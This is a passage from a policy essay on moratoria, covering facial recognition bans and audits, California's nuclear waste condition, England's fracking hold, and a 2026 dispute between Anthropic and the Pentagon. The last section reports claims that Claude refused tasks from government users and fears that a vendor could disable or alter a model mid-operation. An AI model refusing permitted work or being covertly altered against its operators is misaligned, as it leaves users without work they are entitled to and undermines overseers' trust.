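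*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that classifies faces as male or female. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. Products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

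Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the difference. The South African portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types, but the products still did worst on darker-skinned women. All the portraits were posed and reasonably well lit, so error rates on everyday pictures would probably be higher.

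*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on products from the same three companies and from two that the original study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups tested.

| Company | Gap in 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
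| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies in the original study released new versions within seven months, even though nobody was holding their products back. Embarrassment and competition were apparently enough to make them do so. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how those two would have scored in 2017.

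People often cited these studies as evidence against facial recognition. Grother and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them. They tested recognition by running 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

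False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by a factor of more than 100. In the one-to-one tests, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times higher for women than for men. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. Several Chinese algorithms had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that error rates depend heavily on whose photographs developers use for training.

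The one-to-many tests are more relevant to police searches. For these, NIST used 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found more false positives for African American women (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*). Some algorithms did not have this fault, and those with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, reported that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. This is compatible with NIST's larger ratios, because one very small rate can be a hundred times another. But as the calculation above shows, a rate far below 1% can still be too high for searching a large database.

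NIST tested no images from video surveillance, where many police searches start. It also noted that nobody had formally specified, for any use of the technology, how large a difference between groups would be tolerable. A government would have needed such a limit to end a ban on the basis of evidence.

### What would have ended each hold

San Francisco adopted its ban in May 2019, and California's governor signed a narrower law that October. Both decisions came before NIST published its report in December, though NIST had been giving developers results by demographic group since 2017. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM announced their holds in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

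| Hold | What it stopped | Release condition | Research it called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | Use by city departments | None | None |
| Axon, 2019 | Face matching on its police body cameras | Much better accuracy, equal across groups | Work on accuracy and bias |
| California, 2020 | Use with police body cameras | 1 January 2023 | None |
| IBM, 2020 | General-purpose products | None | None |
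| Amazon, 2020 | Police use of its software | One year, in the hope of a law | None |
| Microsoft, 2020 | Sales to US police | A national law | None |

San Francisco's supervisors did not intend their ban as a pause for research. Security Magazine's *San Francisco May Ban the Use of Facial Recognition* (2019) quotes their finding that the danger to civil rights and liberties "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". A draft of the ordinance (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2019) called for reports on any other surveillance technology the board approved, but the board could not approve facial recognition under the same ordinance, so city departments would produce no such reports on it.

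California's law, AB 1215, had more in common with a safety pause. Its backers cited a test in which facial recognition software wrongly matched 26 state lawmakers with criminals. The bill's sponsor, Phil Ting, was among the lawmakers misidentified. Engadget's *California's new police body cam law blocks the use of facial recognition* quotes him calling the technology "not ready for prime time", which implies it might be ready later. But the California Legislature's *CA AB1215* records no appropriation, and the law did not assign anyone to determine when the technology was ready.

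The civil liberties group ACLU California Action argued that body cameras raise the risk of false matches because their pictures are wide-angle and blurred by officers' almost constant movement. Researchers could have tested this by putting cameras on volunteers, filming actors in the street and measuring how often the software picked the wrong person. AB 1215 restricted only law enforcement, so a university could legally have done this at any time during the law's three years.

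Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, came closest to setting a condition that research could meet. In June 2019 its ethics board advised against face matching on the cameras until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races and sexes. The company accepted the advice and said it would keep studying the problem, including ways to reduce bias. But neither Axon nor its board set a maximum error rate, so Axon would decide when the software was good enough.

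The three larger companies named no research. Amazon's two-paragraph statement gave Congress a year to act and mentioned no fault in the software. Microsoft's president said the company would not sell facial recognition to American police until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), Microsoft had no US police departments as customers for the software at the time. Its pledge therefore cost it no existing business and gave it little financial reason to speed up a release.

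IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition probably reduced research on it. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reported that the company told Congress it was leaving the general-purpose business. Digital Trends' *IBM will no longer develop or research facial recognition tech* reported that it would stop developing the technology as well as selling it. Yet in Raji and Buolamwini's test, IBM still needed the most improvement of the three companies that had already improved.

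### Waiting for a legislature

When the companies made their announcements, Congress was considering a bill that, according to Michigan Public (2020), would have limited federal agents' use of facial recognition and banned it on police body cameras. The House passed versions of the bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not. Congress has yet to pass a general law on police use of the technology. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, reports that on 25 September 2026 five Democratic and allied members reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems. It would also require states to pass similar bans to receive some federal grants.

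Amazon gave no reason when it extended its hold indefinitely in 2021, as Common Dreams (2021) noted. The ACLU of Washington welcomed the extension and quoted a lawyer who thought the threats were "identical" to those of a year before. He was right in that nothing Amazon had been waiting for had happened. The hold has outlasted its original purpose, and the public still cannot know what would end it.

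Amazon's moratorium is also narrower than it first seemed. The 2020 announcement referred simply to police use. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found from archived web pages that the limit to "criminal investigations" appeared in Amazon's terms about two weeks later. In May 2026, the terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still barred police departments from comparing faces in criminal investigations but let them search for missing people.

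Those terms also set rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use the feature in criminal investigations. For example, a trained person must examine the evidence before the agency acts on a match, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the software. The terms define a law enforcement agency but not a police department. This matters because the US Justice Department disclosed in early 2024 that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis software. The disclosure mentioned finding weapons and nudity in images, but not matching faces. Amazon said nothing in it indicated a breach, and the FBI declined to tell Computer Weekly which Rekognition features it could use.

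Outsiders have had trouble checking Amazon's promise from the start. Six days after the announcement, Congressman Jimmy Gomez (2020) wrote to ask Amazon how it would carry out the hold, and complained that it had mostly ignored his questions for almost two years. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reports that a former employee later alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition to police there, which Amazon denies.

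Senator Steven Bradford's bill to make California's ban permanent failed in 2022, and the ban expired as scheduled on 1 January 2023. A bill introduced that year to restore it included findings that the expired law had prevented misidentification, but it did not pass either. The state had learned almost nothing new about body cameras in three years, so legislators on both sides were still relying on evidence from 2019.

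In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature authorised it. In 2022, the legislature authorised it for a list of purposes but prohibited live tracking of people in public. Virginia's legislators could meet the condition they had set, while Amazon and Microsoft were waiting for politicians who had not promised to act.

The Virginia law also used research, by requiring an algorithm that has correctly matched people at least 98% of the time in a NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The 98% figure measures how often the software finds the right person, but the main danger to innocent people is how often it finds the wrong one, which the law limits only through the vaguer requirement about variation. The best algorithms had also passed 98% in NIST's tests several years before the law, so the requirement screened existing products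 but gave developers little reason to improve them.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022, after a sharp rise in murders. The council didn't base the reversal on a new accuracy study, but it made the police report their searches, and those reports provided some of the evidence that a moratorium might have required beforehand. Politico reviewed the records in 2023 and found that the police had completed about 15 searches in roughly a year, nearly all for Black suspects. Most had failed to identify anyone, and only one had led to an arrest. There were too few searches to estimate an error rate, but the results suggest that the council had expected too much of the technology.

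In February 2025 the European Union's AI Act permanently banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law allowing these uses, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve each one. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. These conditions do not include an accuracy trial, although officials must report each year on how police have used the exceptions. Searches of recorded images remain legal under separate rules.

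American cities and states were still working on new rules in late 2026. Maui Now's *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill* (2026) reported in September that a council committee in Hawaii had put off a bill on facial recognition, which local police had not yet started using. Lane's *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (2026) reported that by August a New York City bill to stop businesses from scanning customers' faces had the support of the mayor's administration and a majority of the council. In November, Ban the Scan's campaign page, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, still listed the bill as a proposal, alongside four state bills.

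### Other suppliers and neighbouring forces

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, foresaw the weakness of company moratoria. Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police* quotes his warning that if responsible companies left the market, others "not prepared to take a stand" would supply it. NIST had tested algorithms from 99 developers in 2019, and most police forces bought from specialists such as NEC and Idemia rather than from the famous technology companies. Clearview AI, a newer supplier, had built a database of billions of photographs copied from websites. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police.

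IBM returned to part of the market in 2023, when it won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometric system that includes face matching for police and immigration officials. The company said this was consistent with its 2020 promise because the system was neither a general-purpose product nor for mass surveillance. The wording of the promise plausibly supports that defence, but the contract would have surprised many people who heard the promise in 2020.

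Police can also get around a city's ban by asking other forces to run searches. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that officers in San Francisco had asked outside agencies for at least five face searches since the ban, though none had produced a match. In Austin, Texas, which had also restricted the technology, police had obtained results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force. San Francisco's Administrative Code now makes it unlawful for a department even to obtain or use the technology on city software or devices, so the gap came less from the wording than from detectives knowing people elsewhere who could still run a search.

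Ban the Scan counts more than 22,000 searches by the New York police between 2016 and 2019. San Francisco's five known searches in about five years are a far lower rate, even allowing for New York's population, which is roughly ten times larger. The true total must be higher because some requests went unrecorded, and it may be considerably higher. Still, San Francisco's ban appears to have prevented nearly all the searches that its police would otherwise have made.

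Facial recognition use went further beyond the rules in New Orleans, which loosened its ban in 2022 to allow searches for particular suspects in violent crimes. From 2023, according to the Washington Post, a private charity called Project NOLA used more than 200 cameras to watch for wanted people and sent live alerts to officers' phones. The police chief suspended the alerts in April 2025 while her staff checked whether they were legal. Many of the arrests that followed from the alerts had never appeared in the reports that the council required, because the police did not own the cameras.

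In December 2025, Axon began a trial of face-matching body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada, who compared passers-by with a list of several thousand people. Axon described the trial as early field research. The former chair of the ethics board that had advised against the product in 2019 criticised the company for going ahead without enough public debate or independent testing. If Axon had published a required error rate in 2019, outsiders could now check whether the cameras meet it.

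### Research done while the holds stood

NIST continued to produce the most systematic evidence on accuracy. In July 2022 it proposed ways to combine the differences between many demographic groups into a single measure, which would make it easier for buyers to compare algorithms. This followed from its 2019 plan to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. NIST tests with photographs the government already has, and developers submit algorithms largely because good results help them sell. No moratorium prompted this work, and a complete ban on sales would have removed much of the developers' reason to take part.

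The US National Academies published a broad review, *Facial Recognition Technology*, in January 2024. The committee found that accuracy had improved greatly but that some systems still made more false matches for certain groups. It recommended federal rules, training for users and more research on both performance and social effects. It doubted that a total ban was practical but supported limits on particular uses. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, which both use the technology, sponsored the study. The bans may have added to the political pressure for such a review, but no city or company had made lifting its ban depend on one.

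In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court thus identified a missing test, which the American holds had not done. The force largely stopped using the cameras on the public, and joined London's Metropolitan Police in commissioning a trial from the National Physical Laboratory.

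The laboratory's researchers sent about 400 volunteers through crowds during police operations in 2022 and counted how often the cameras recognised them. With a list of 10,000 wanted people and the threshold the police normally used, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers it should have and gave a false alert for about one in 6,000 passers-by. At that threshold the researchers found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, but at lower thresholds Black people set off more false alerts.

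Suppose 60,000 people walk past the cameras and five of them are on the list. On these figures, the police can expect about ten false alerts and four or five correct ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what officers do next, since a brief identity check is much less serious than an arrest.

After the results came out in 2023, South Wales Police announced that it would resume live use of facial recognition. This is the best evidence in the field that a hold can lead to research. It worked because the court had named a specific failure and the force wanted to use its cameras again. But London's police, who had not stopped using the technology, helped pay for the trial and supplied some of the crowds, so a similar study might have happened without the hold, perhaps later.

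The National Physical Laboratory also tested the software that British police use to search the national database of custody photographs. In results the government published in December 2025, the false positive rate at one setting was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people overall and 9.9% for Black women. According to the Guardian, police leaders had earlier raised the match threshold to reduce the bias, but reversed the decision after forces complained of getting far fewer leads. The government said it had bought a better algorithm, but with no moratorium in force, police kept using the old one in the meantime. A rule suspending searches above a stated error rate would have given them a strong reason to replace it sooner.

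Researchers also needed police to use the technology in order to study whether it reduces crime. In 2022, Thaddeus Johnson, a criminologist at Georgia State University, and his colleagues published a study that linked police facial recognition with more arrests of Black people and fewer of white people. In 2024 they published a study of 268 American cities over more than two decades. Cities that adopted the technology had larger falls in homicide and other serious violence, with no sign of wider racial gaps in arrests for violent crime.

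The later study is somewhat stronger because it followed the same cities over time. But cities that buy facial recognition probably also buy other new equipment and hire analysts, so the effects are hard to separate. Bans could provide cities for comparison, particularly where a council stops an existing programme for reasons unrelated to crime. There have been few such cases so far, and New Orleans is a poor one because murders helped end the ban.

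The clearest evidence of harm comes from wrongful arrests. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because software had matched his driving licence photograph with a blurry image of a shoplifter. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face search alone. Ban the Scan lists an April 2026 ACLU article reporting more than a dozen known wrongful arrests nationwide. Mills reports that the ACLU filed two more lawsuits in 2026 over arrests that followed false matches, one in Maryland and one in Florida.

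Researchers can't work out from these cases how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest, because nobody knows the total number of searches or how many mistaken suspects never learned that software was involved. The cases do show how the mistakes happen. In Detroit, the software produced a wrong candidate, and detectives then showed the photograph to a witness who had only watched the security video. Better algorithms would make wrong candidates rarer, but police managers could have prevented the second error without new research by requiring independent evidence before an arrest.

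Lawyers and journalists learned all this from places that had kept using the technology, and the people arrested there were harmed. Under a hold with a research exemption, a police force could have learned some of it more safely, for example by running face searches on closed cases in which the culprit was already known and forbidding its detectives to act on the results. No American city with a ban seems to have tried this.

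### What better accuracy cannot answer

The case for a temporary hold relied heavily on error rates, which have fallen in the best systems. Legislators who supported California's ban because the software wasn't ready now have a weaker argument for restoring it. Campaigners often cited errors because this persuaded people who weren't otherwise worried about surveillance, but many campaigners had objected to the surveillance itself all along. When San Francisco passed its ban, the digital rights group EFF warned that even if developers fixed the errors, the technology could soon be used to follow people in real time.

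Under this objection, greater accuracy makes things worse. A camera network that is nearly always right can record who attends a protest, visits a clinic or meets a journalist across a whole city at little cost, while one that often mistakes one person for another does this poorly. AI can similarly build a picture of someone's life from personal data that a government has bought. Police can answer that they would search only for serious criminals, and the EU's exceptions are meant to hold them to that. Whether such limits last depends on what courts, legislators and later governments do, which testing an algorithm cannot predict.

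Social scientists can still study whether people avoid demonstrations when they know that cameras may identify them, and auditors can check whether police keep to the permitted uses. But someone who thinks the state should not be able to identify everyone in a crowd can object without waiting for the results. Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, has used facial recognition to correctly identify and turn away lawyers who were suing it.

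## Energy moratoria that waited for missing evidence

Two long-running energy holds specified the finding that would end them, which almost none of the American holds on facial recognition did. Since 1976 California has barred new nuclear power plants until there is a demonstrated way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. Since November 2019, except for five weeks, England has stopped companies from fracturing shale for gas until there is compelling new evidence about the earthquakes this can cause. Nobody has met either condition. California depended on research by the federal government, which a state can't direct. England's hold stopped work on the gas wells, which had provided the most useful data.

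### California's condition on nuclear waste

California's ban on new nuclear reactors is an amendment to the 1974 law that created the state's energy commission, according to *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026), a paper from the Independent Institute, a think tank, that argues for repeal. The ban exempts named reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre. Before any other reactor can be built, the commission must find that there is a "demonstrated technology or means" of disposing of high-level nuclear waste, according to the text on LegalFix, a legal reference site. The federal government must also have approved the method, and the commission must report its reasons to the legislature. High-level waste is mostly spent reactor fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

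Few holds have had such a clear condition, and the commission that judges whether it has been met does not sell reactors. The commission concluded in 1978 that nobody had met the condition, and it reached the same conclusion in 2005. Both times the commissioners were reviewing other people's work. They could not approve a repository themselves, because federal law gives that power to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

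Finland has dug a deep repository for spent fuel at Onkalo, but even if it works perfectly, California could not lift its ban until an American agency approved the method.

### The Supreme Court's decision

Two utilities sued, arguing that federal law did not allow a state ban. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. The federal government alone regulates radiation safety at nuclear plants, while the states decide whether they need a plant and can afford it. California said it was worried about cost. If there is nowhere to send spent fuel, a reactor's storage pool eventually fills up, and the owner may have to shut down a plant that customers are still paying for. The justices accepted this explanation and declined to look for a hidden motive. They also said that a state could not stop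 construction over safety fears.

Legally, then, a moratorium that lasts until waste can be disposed of safely counts as a measure about electricity bills. California can therefore refuse new plants for as long as the disposal problem lasts, but it can't license its own repository and declare the problem solved.

### The federal programme

For a few years the condition looked achievable. Shortly before the ruling, Congress had passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which provides for repositories and a research programme (U.S. Department of Energy, 2023). Utilities paid a fee on every unit of nuclear electricity, and the Department of Energy was supposed to start collecting their waste by 1998. The justices remarked that the new act might persuade states to allow reactors again, but left that decision to the states.

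In 1987 Congress narrowed the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state whose politicians fought the plan for decades. The department applied for a licence in 2008 but tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project. NRC staff finished their safety evaluation in January 2015. They found that the repository would meet most of the requirements, including those for the very long period after closure, but that the department lacked the necessary rights to land and water. The NRC never issued a licence.

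Scientists had therefore done much of the research, but the government lacked a site where people would accept the waste. Further experiments on rock or steel would not have solved that problem.

California's ban had almost no influence on any of this and probably led to almost no research. Reactors all over the country needed a repository, and the department lost nothing when one state went without new plants. The companies whose GM crops Britain held back had to help with the field trials or give up the market, but the people who could have met California's condition didn't need anything the state was withholding.

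California also gave up little under the ban at first. American utilities stopped ordering reactors at the end of the 1970s, largely because of the expense, so the ban probably stopped few plants from being built. The state may be giving up more now that some companies want to build smaller reactors.

### Attempts to exempt new reactors

Some states have dropped the condition. Wisconsin repealed a similar one in 2016, although no repository had opened. California's legislators have instead tried to exempt particular kinds of reactor. The Climate Center, an environmental group, opposed an early bill to exempt small modular reactors, which companies hope to build largely in factories. A later bill, AB 305, would have exempted reactors of up to 300 megawatts (BillTrack50, 2025). It died about a year after it was introduced.

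In February 2026 Assemblymember Lisa Calderon proposed a much broader exemption in AB 2647, which would have covered any reactor whose design the NRC had licensed (Davis Vanguard, 2026). Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026) noted that this would effectively end the ban. Calderon said the state had to consider nuclear power because of its energy goals, which include 100% clean energy by 2045 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) also pointed to rising power demand from artificial intelligence. Neither reason addresses where the spent fuel will end up, and a design licence doesn't either, because it covers only how the reactor works.

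After environmental groups objected, lawmakers turned the bill into a study, according to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September (Newsroom America, 2026). The energy commission must assess by 1 July 2027 what advanced nuclear technology could do for the state, according to a California Senate committee analysis. California has now ordered research connected with its ban, fifty years after imposing it, but the study cannot provide a federally approved place for reactor waste.

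A narrower bill, AB 1757, would have exempted microreactors, which are small enough to transport. In their analysis for the California Legislature, committee staff objected that the NRC had never licensed one, as far as they could tell, and that moving reactors and fuel by road or rail would increase the risk of accidents and sabotage. Citizen Portal reported that Phoebe Lind of Radiant, a microreactor company, told the committee that the company would manage its fuel off site. Customers would then have no waste to store, but Radiant would still need somewhere to put it. The bill stalled in committee.

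### England's hold on shale gas

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, means pumping fluid down a well at high enough pressure to crack the rock and release gas. If the pressure reaches a fault, the fault may slip and cause an earthquake. Companies have fractured only three shale wells in Britain, all near Blackpool in Lancashire. The figures in the table come from *Recent scientific advances in the understanding of induced seismicity from hydraulic fracturing* (Baptie, Segou and colleagues, 2022), a British Geological Survey review.

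| Well | Year | Largest tremor (magnitude) | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preese Hall 1 | 2011 | 2.3 | A first hold, then new rules |
| Preston New Road 1z | 2018 | 1.6 | A few people felt it |
| Preston New Road 2 | 2019 | 2.9 | Work ended after 7 of 47 planned stages |

The first hold ended in 2012 with a rule for managing tremors, although nobody could yet predict them. Under this "traffic light" system, a company had to stop pumping when a tremor reached the red light at magnitude 0.5, which is far too weak to feel. But the magnitude 2.9 tremor on 26 August 2019, which people several kilometres away felt strongly, came almost 72 hours after the last injection, when pumping had already stopped. Regulators had also set the amber warning at magnitude 0.0, only half a unit below the red light. Baptie and colleagues recommend a gap of up to two units, so that a company has a chance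 to change its operations.

On 2 November 2019 the government stopped giving consent for fracking until compelling new evidence addressed its concerns about predicting and managing tremors. The government specified no acceptable magnitude or error rate, so ministers would have to decide for themselves what was compelling. The ban had no expiry date, so it would continue by default.

### What geologists could and couldn't predict

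The hold led to some research. In March 2020 the regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, commissioned four studies of the second Preston New Road well. The regulator concluded that it was "not yet possible to accurately predict the seismic response" to fracking, and that attempts to limit tremors had been largely unsuccessful. It also commissioned the forecasting work described in the British Geological Survey's *Scientists test a new model to understand and forecast seismicity*. The hold did not prompt a larger university programme on shale gas, which had begun in July 2018.

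In April 2022 ministers asked the Geological Survey whether the science had progressed enough for them to reconsider the moratorium, according to the UK government's *Review of the geological science of shale gas fracturing* (2022). The survey responded by reviewing existing studies, without drilling new wells or doing new monitoring.

Baptie and colleagues did find progress. Geologists can learn something about large tremors from small ones, because the number of tremors usually falls about tenfold with each one-point increase in magnitude. A well that sets off 1,000 tremors of magnitude 0 or more should produce, on average, about ten of at least magnitude 2 and one of at least magnitude 3. Machine learning can now find at least ten times as many small tremors in the same recordings. Researchers had also fitted a statistical model to the first Preston New Road well and used it to make informative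 forecasts of how often tremors would occur at the second.

But such averages can't be used to predict when the largest tremor will come, or whether the fluid will reach a large fault. Estimates of the largest possible tremor based on the volume of fluid had been too low at Preston New Road. Even a detailed three-dimensional survey of the site hadn't shown the faults that caused the biggest tremors. Ministers had asked whether other parts of England might be safer, but geologists had too little information about the rock there to rule out similar trouble.

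More wells would have helped answer these questions, but the hold prevented companies from fracturing them. In the United States and Canada, geologists can link about 1% of fractured wells to earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, while in some districts over 30% of wells have caused earthquakes of any size. If wells behave independently, a company would need nine wells without a magnitude 3 earthquake to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 30% of wells in an English district would cause one. To show that the rate was below 1%, it would need about 300.

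The moratorium still allowed geologists to survey other shale areas and drill ordinary boreholes to measure the stress in the rock. Baptie and colleagues found that both kinds of data were scarce, but companies had little reason to pay for this work without a prospect of selling gas. The government had set the condition without making anyone responsible for collecting the missing data.

### Five weeks in autumn 2022

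The British Geological Survey sent its review to the government on 5 July 2022, according to its *Scientific report published* (2022). Liz Truss's new government published the review on 22 September and lifted the hold on fracking the same day. The review did not show that anyone could reliably predict the tremors. Jacob Rees-Mogg, the business secretary, used this as an argument for fracking, saying that there had been only three wells and companies had to drill more to get the data. He also thought the country should tolerate more risk and disturbance to secure its energy supply, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up gas prices.

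Rees-Mogg's argument about data was reasonable, and Gans makes a similar case for learning about AI through use. But his argument supports a few closely monitored test wells, with a limit on their number and a promise to publish the results. He instead allowed fracking in general to resume, subject to local support.

Truss resigned in October, the day after a chaotic vote on fracking in the House of Commons. On 27 October Rishi Sunak's government restored the moratorium with its old condition. No company had fractured a well while it was lifted. The scientific evidence hadn't changed in that time, so it can't explain why ministers reversed the decision. They could do so easily because the moratorium was only a policy on granting consents. California's ban is a statute, and every attempt to repeal it has failed.

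The hold was still in force in September 2026, when the energy minister Martin McCluskey defended it in Parliament, according to Drill or Drop's *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026). It covers only operations that use more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in one stage or 10,000 in total, and companies want to fracture rock with less fluid than that at three sites in Yorkshire and Lincolnshire. McCluskey said there was no clear evidence that lower-volume fracking caused tremors people could feel. Alison Hume, the Labour MP for one of the areas, said there was strong evidence that it carried the same risks.

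Fluid volume is a doubtful basis for the moratorium's threshold. Smaller injections probably cause fewer tremors, but Baptie and colleagues found that where a fault extends beyond the fractured rock, local geology also determines how large a tremor can be. If the companies go ahead, their wells will provide some new data, though McCluskey said the wells target different types of rock from shale.

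A permanent ban may soon replace the hold. Campaigners had complained in 350.org's *Ban fracking* petition that a future government could overturn a mere pause. The government's Energy Independence Bill, which had its first reading on 4 November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Energy Independence Bill*, 2026), aims to block fracking permanently (Holder, *Energy Independence Bill*, 2026). If it does, Parliament would have to change the law again before shale-gas fracking could restart, even if there were new evidence about earthquakes.

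### When an unmet condition is the right result

Supporters of both holds can say the holds worked as intended. Governments asked for proof that a danger was under control, nobody could provide it, and the activity did not go ahead. In the earlier worked example, if the chance of danger is above one in three, keeping a ban because the research failed is better than allowing the use.

Both dangers are real. Fettus (2019) complained in *Congress needs to start over on nuclear waste* of thousands of tons of radioactive waste stranded on California's coast. In December 2018 a magnitude 5.7 earthquake in Sichuan, China, injured 17 people and brought down nine houses, and researchers have presented evidence that fracking caused it. An earthquake that large seems unlikely in Lancashire, which is much further from the edge of a tectonic plate. But a study that Baptie and colleagues cite found that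 a tremor between magnitude 3.5 and 4.5 at Preston New Road would probably damage many buildings, some of them seriously.

This defence is stronger for California, whose stated worry is that spent fuel has no permanent disposal site. That remains true whether the obstacle is geology or politics in Nevada. The best objection is that the alternatives also do harm. Utilities have stored spent fuel in steel and concrete casks for decades, and the waste from a few more reactors might do less damage than the gas that power stations burn instead.

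We can learn less about the danger from England's unmet condition, because the moratorium limited what anyone could find out. It also left the benefits uncertain. Richard Tice, a Reform MP, told Parliament that companies had invested more than £200 million in British shale gas, and that this proved they believed the reserves were very considerable. Their belief doesn't show how much gas they could extract. Someone has to drill to find out, as with the undersea oil in Fisher and Hanemann's example. People who oppose new gas production because of climate change don't need the answer, but anyone who would accept fracking if it were safe and worthwhile still has to judge it largely from three wells near Blackpool.

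## Autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance in AI contracts

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold back a government, the reverse of the energy cases, in which governments held back companies by refusing permission. The company would not let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded a contract without either exclusion. When Anthropic refused, the government declared the company a risk to national security.

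Both exclusions are use-specific holds written into a contract, but better engineering might answer only the objection to autonomous weapons.

### How the dispute unfolded

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, had looser terms than the commercial product, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon nevertheless gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

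That autumn the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so other suppliers would face the same demand.

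Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the threats were contradictory, because Hegseth was treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

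On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

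### The government's case

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government and accepted that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that Claude would work when a commander needed it. Anthropic trains its models to follow principles the company wrote, and Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation already under way.

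Michael set out further reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He feared that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war, or that the model might contain hidden biases. He wrote that the company had asked for an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the exclusions. He also said Anthropic had damaged trust by taking its case to the press while private talks continued.

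The argument about democratic accountability doesn't depend on any of these facts. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the appeals court. It argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly said in a statement carried by WFMD, a Maryland radio station, that the military needed full access to any model built into its sensitive systems.

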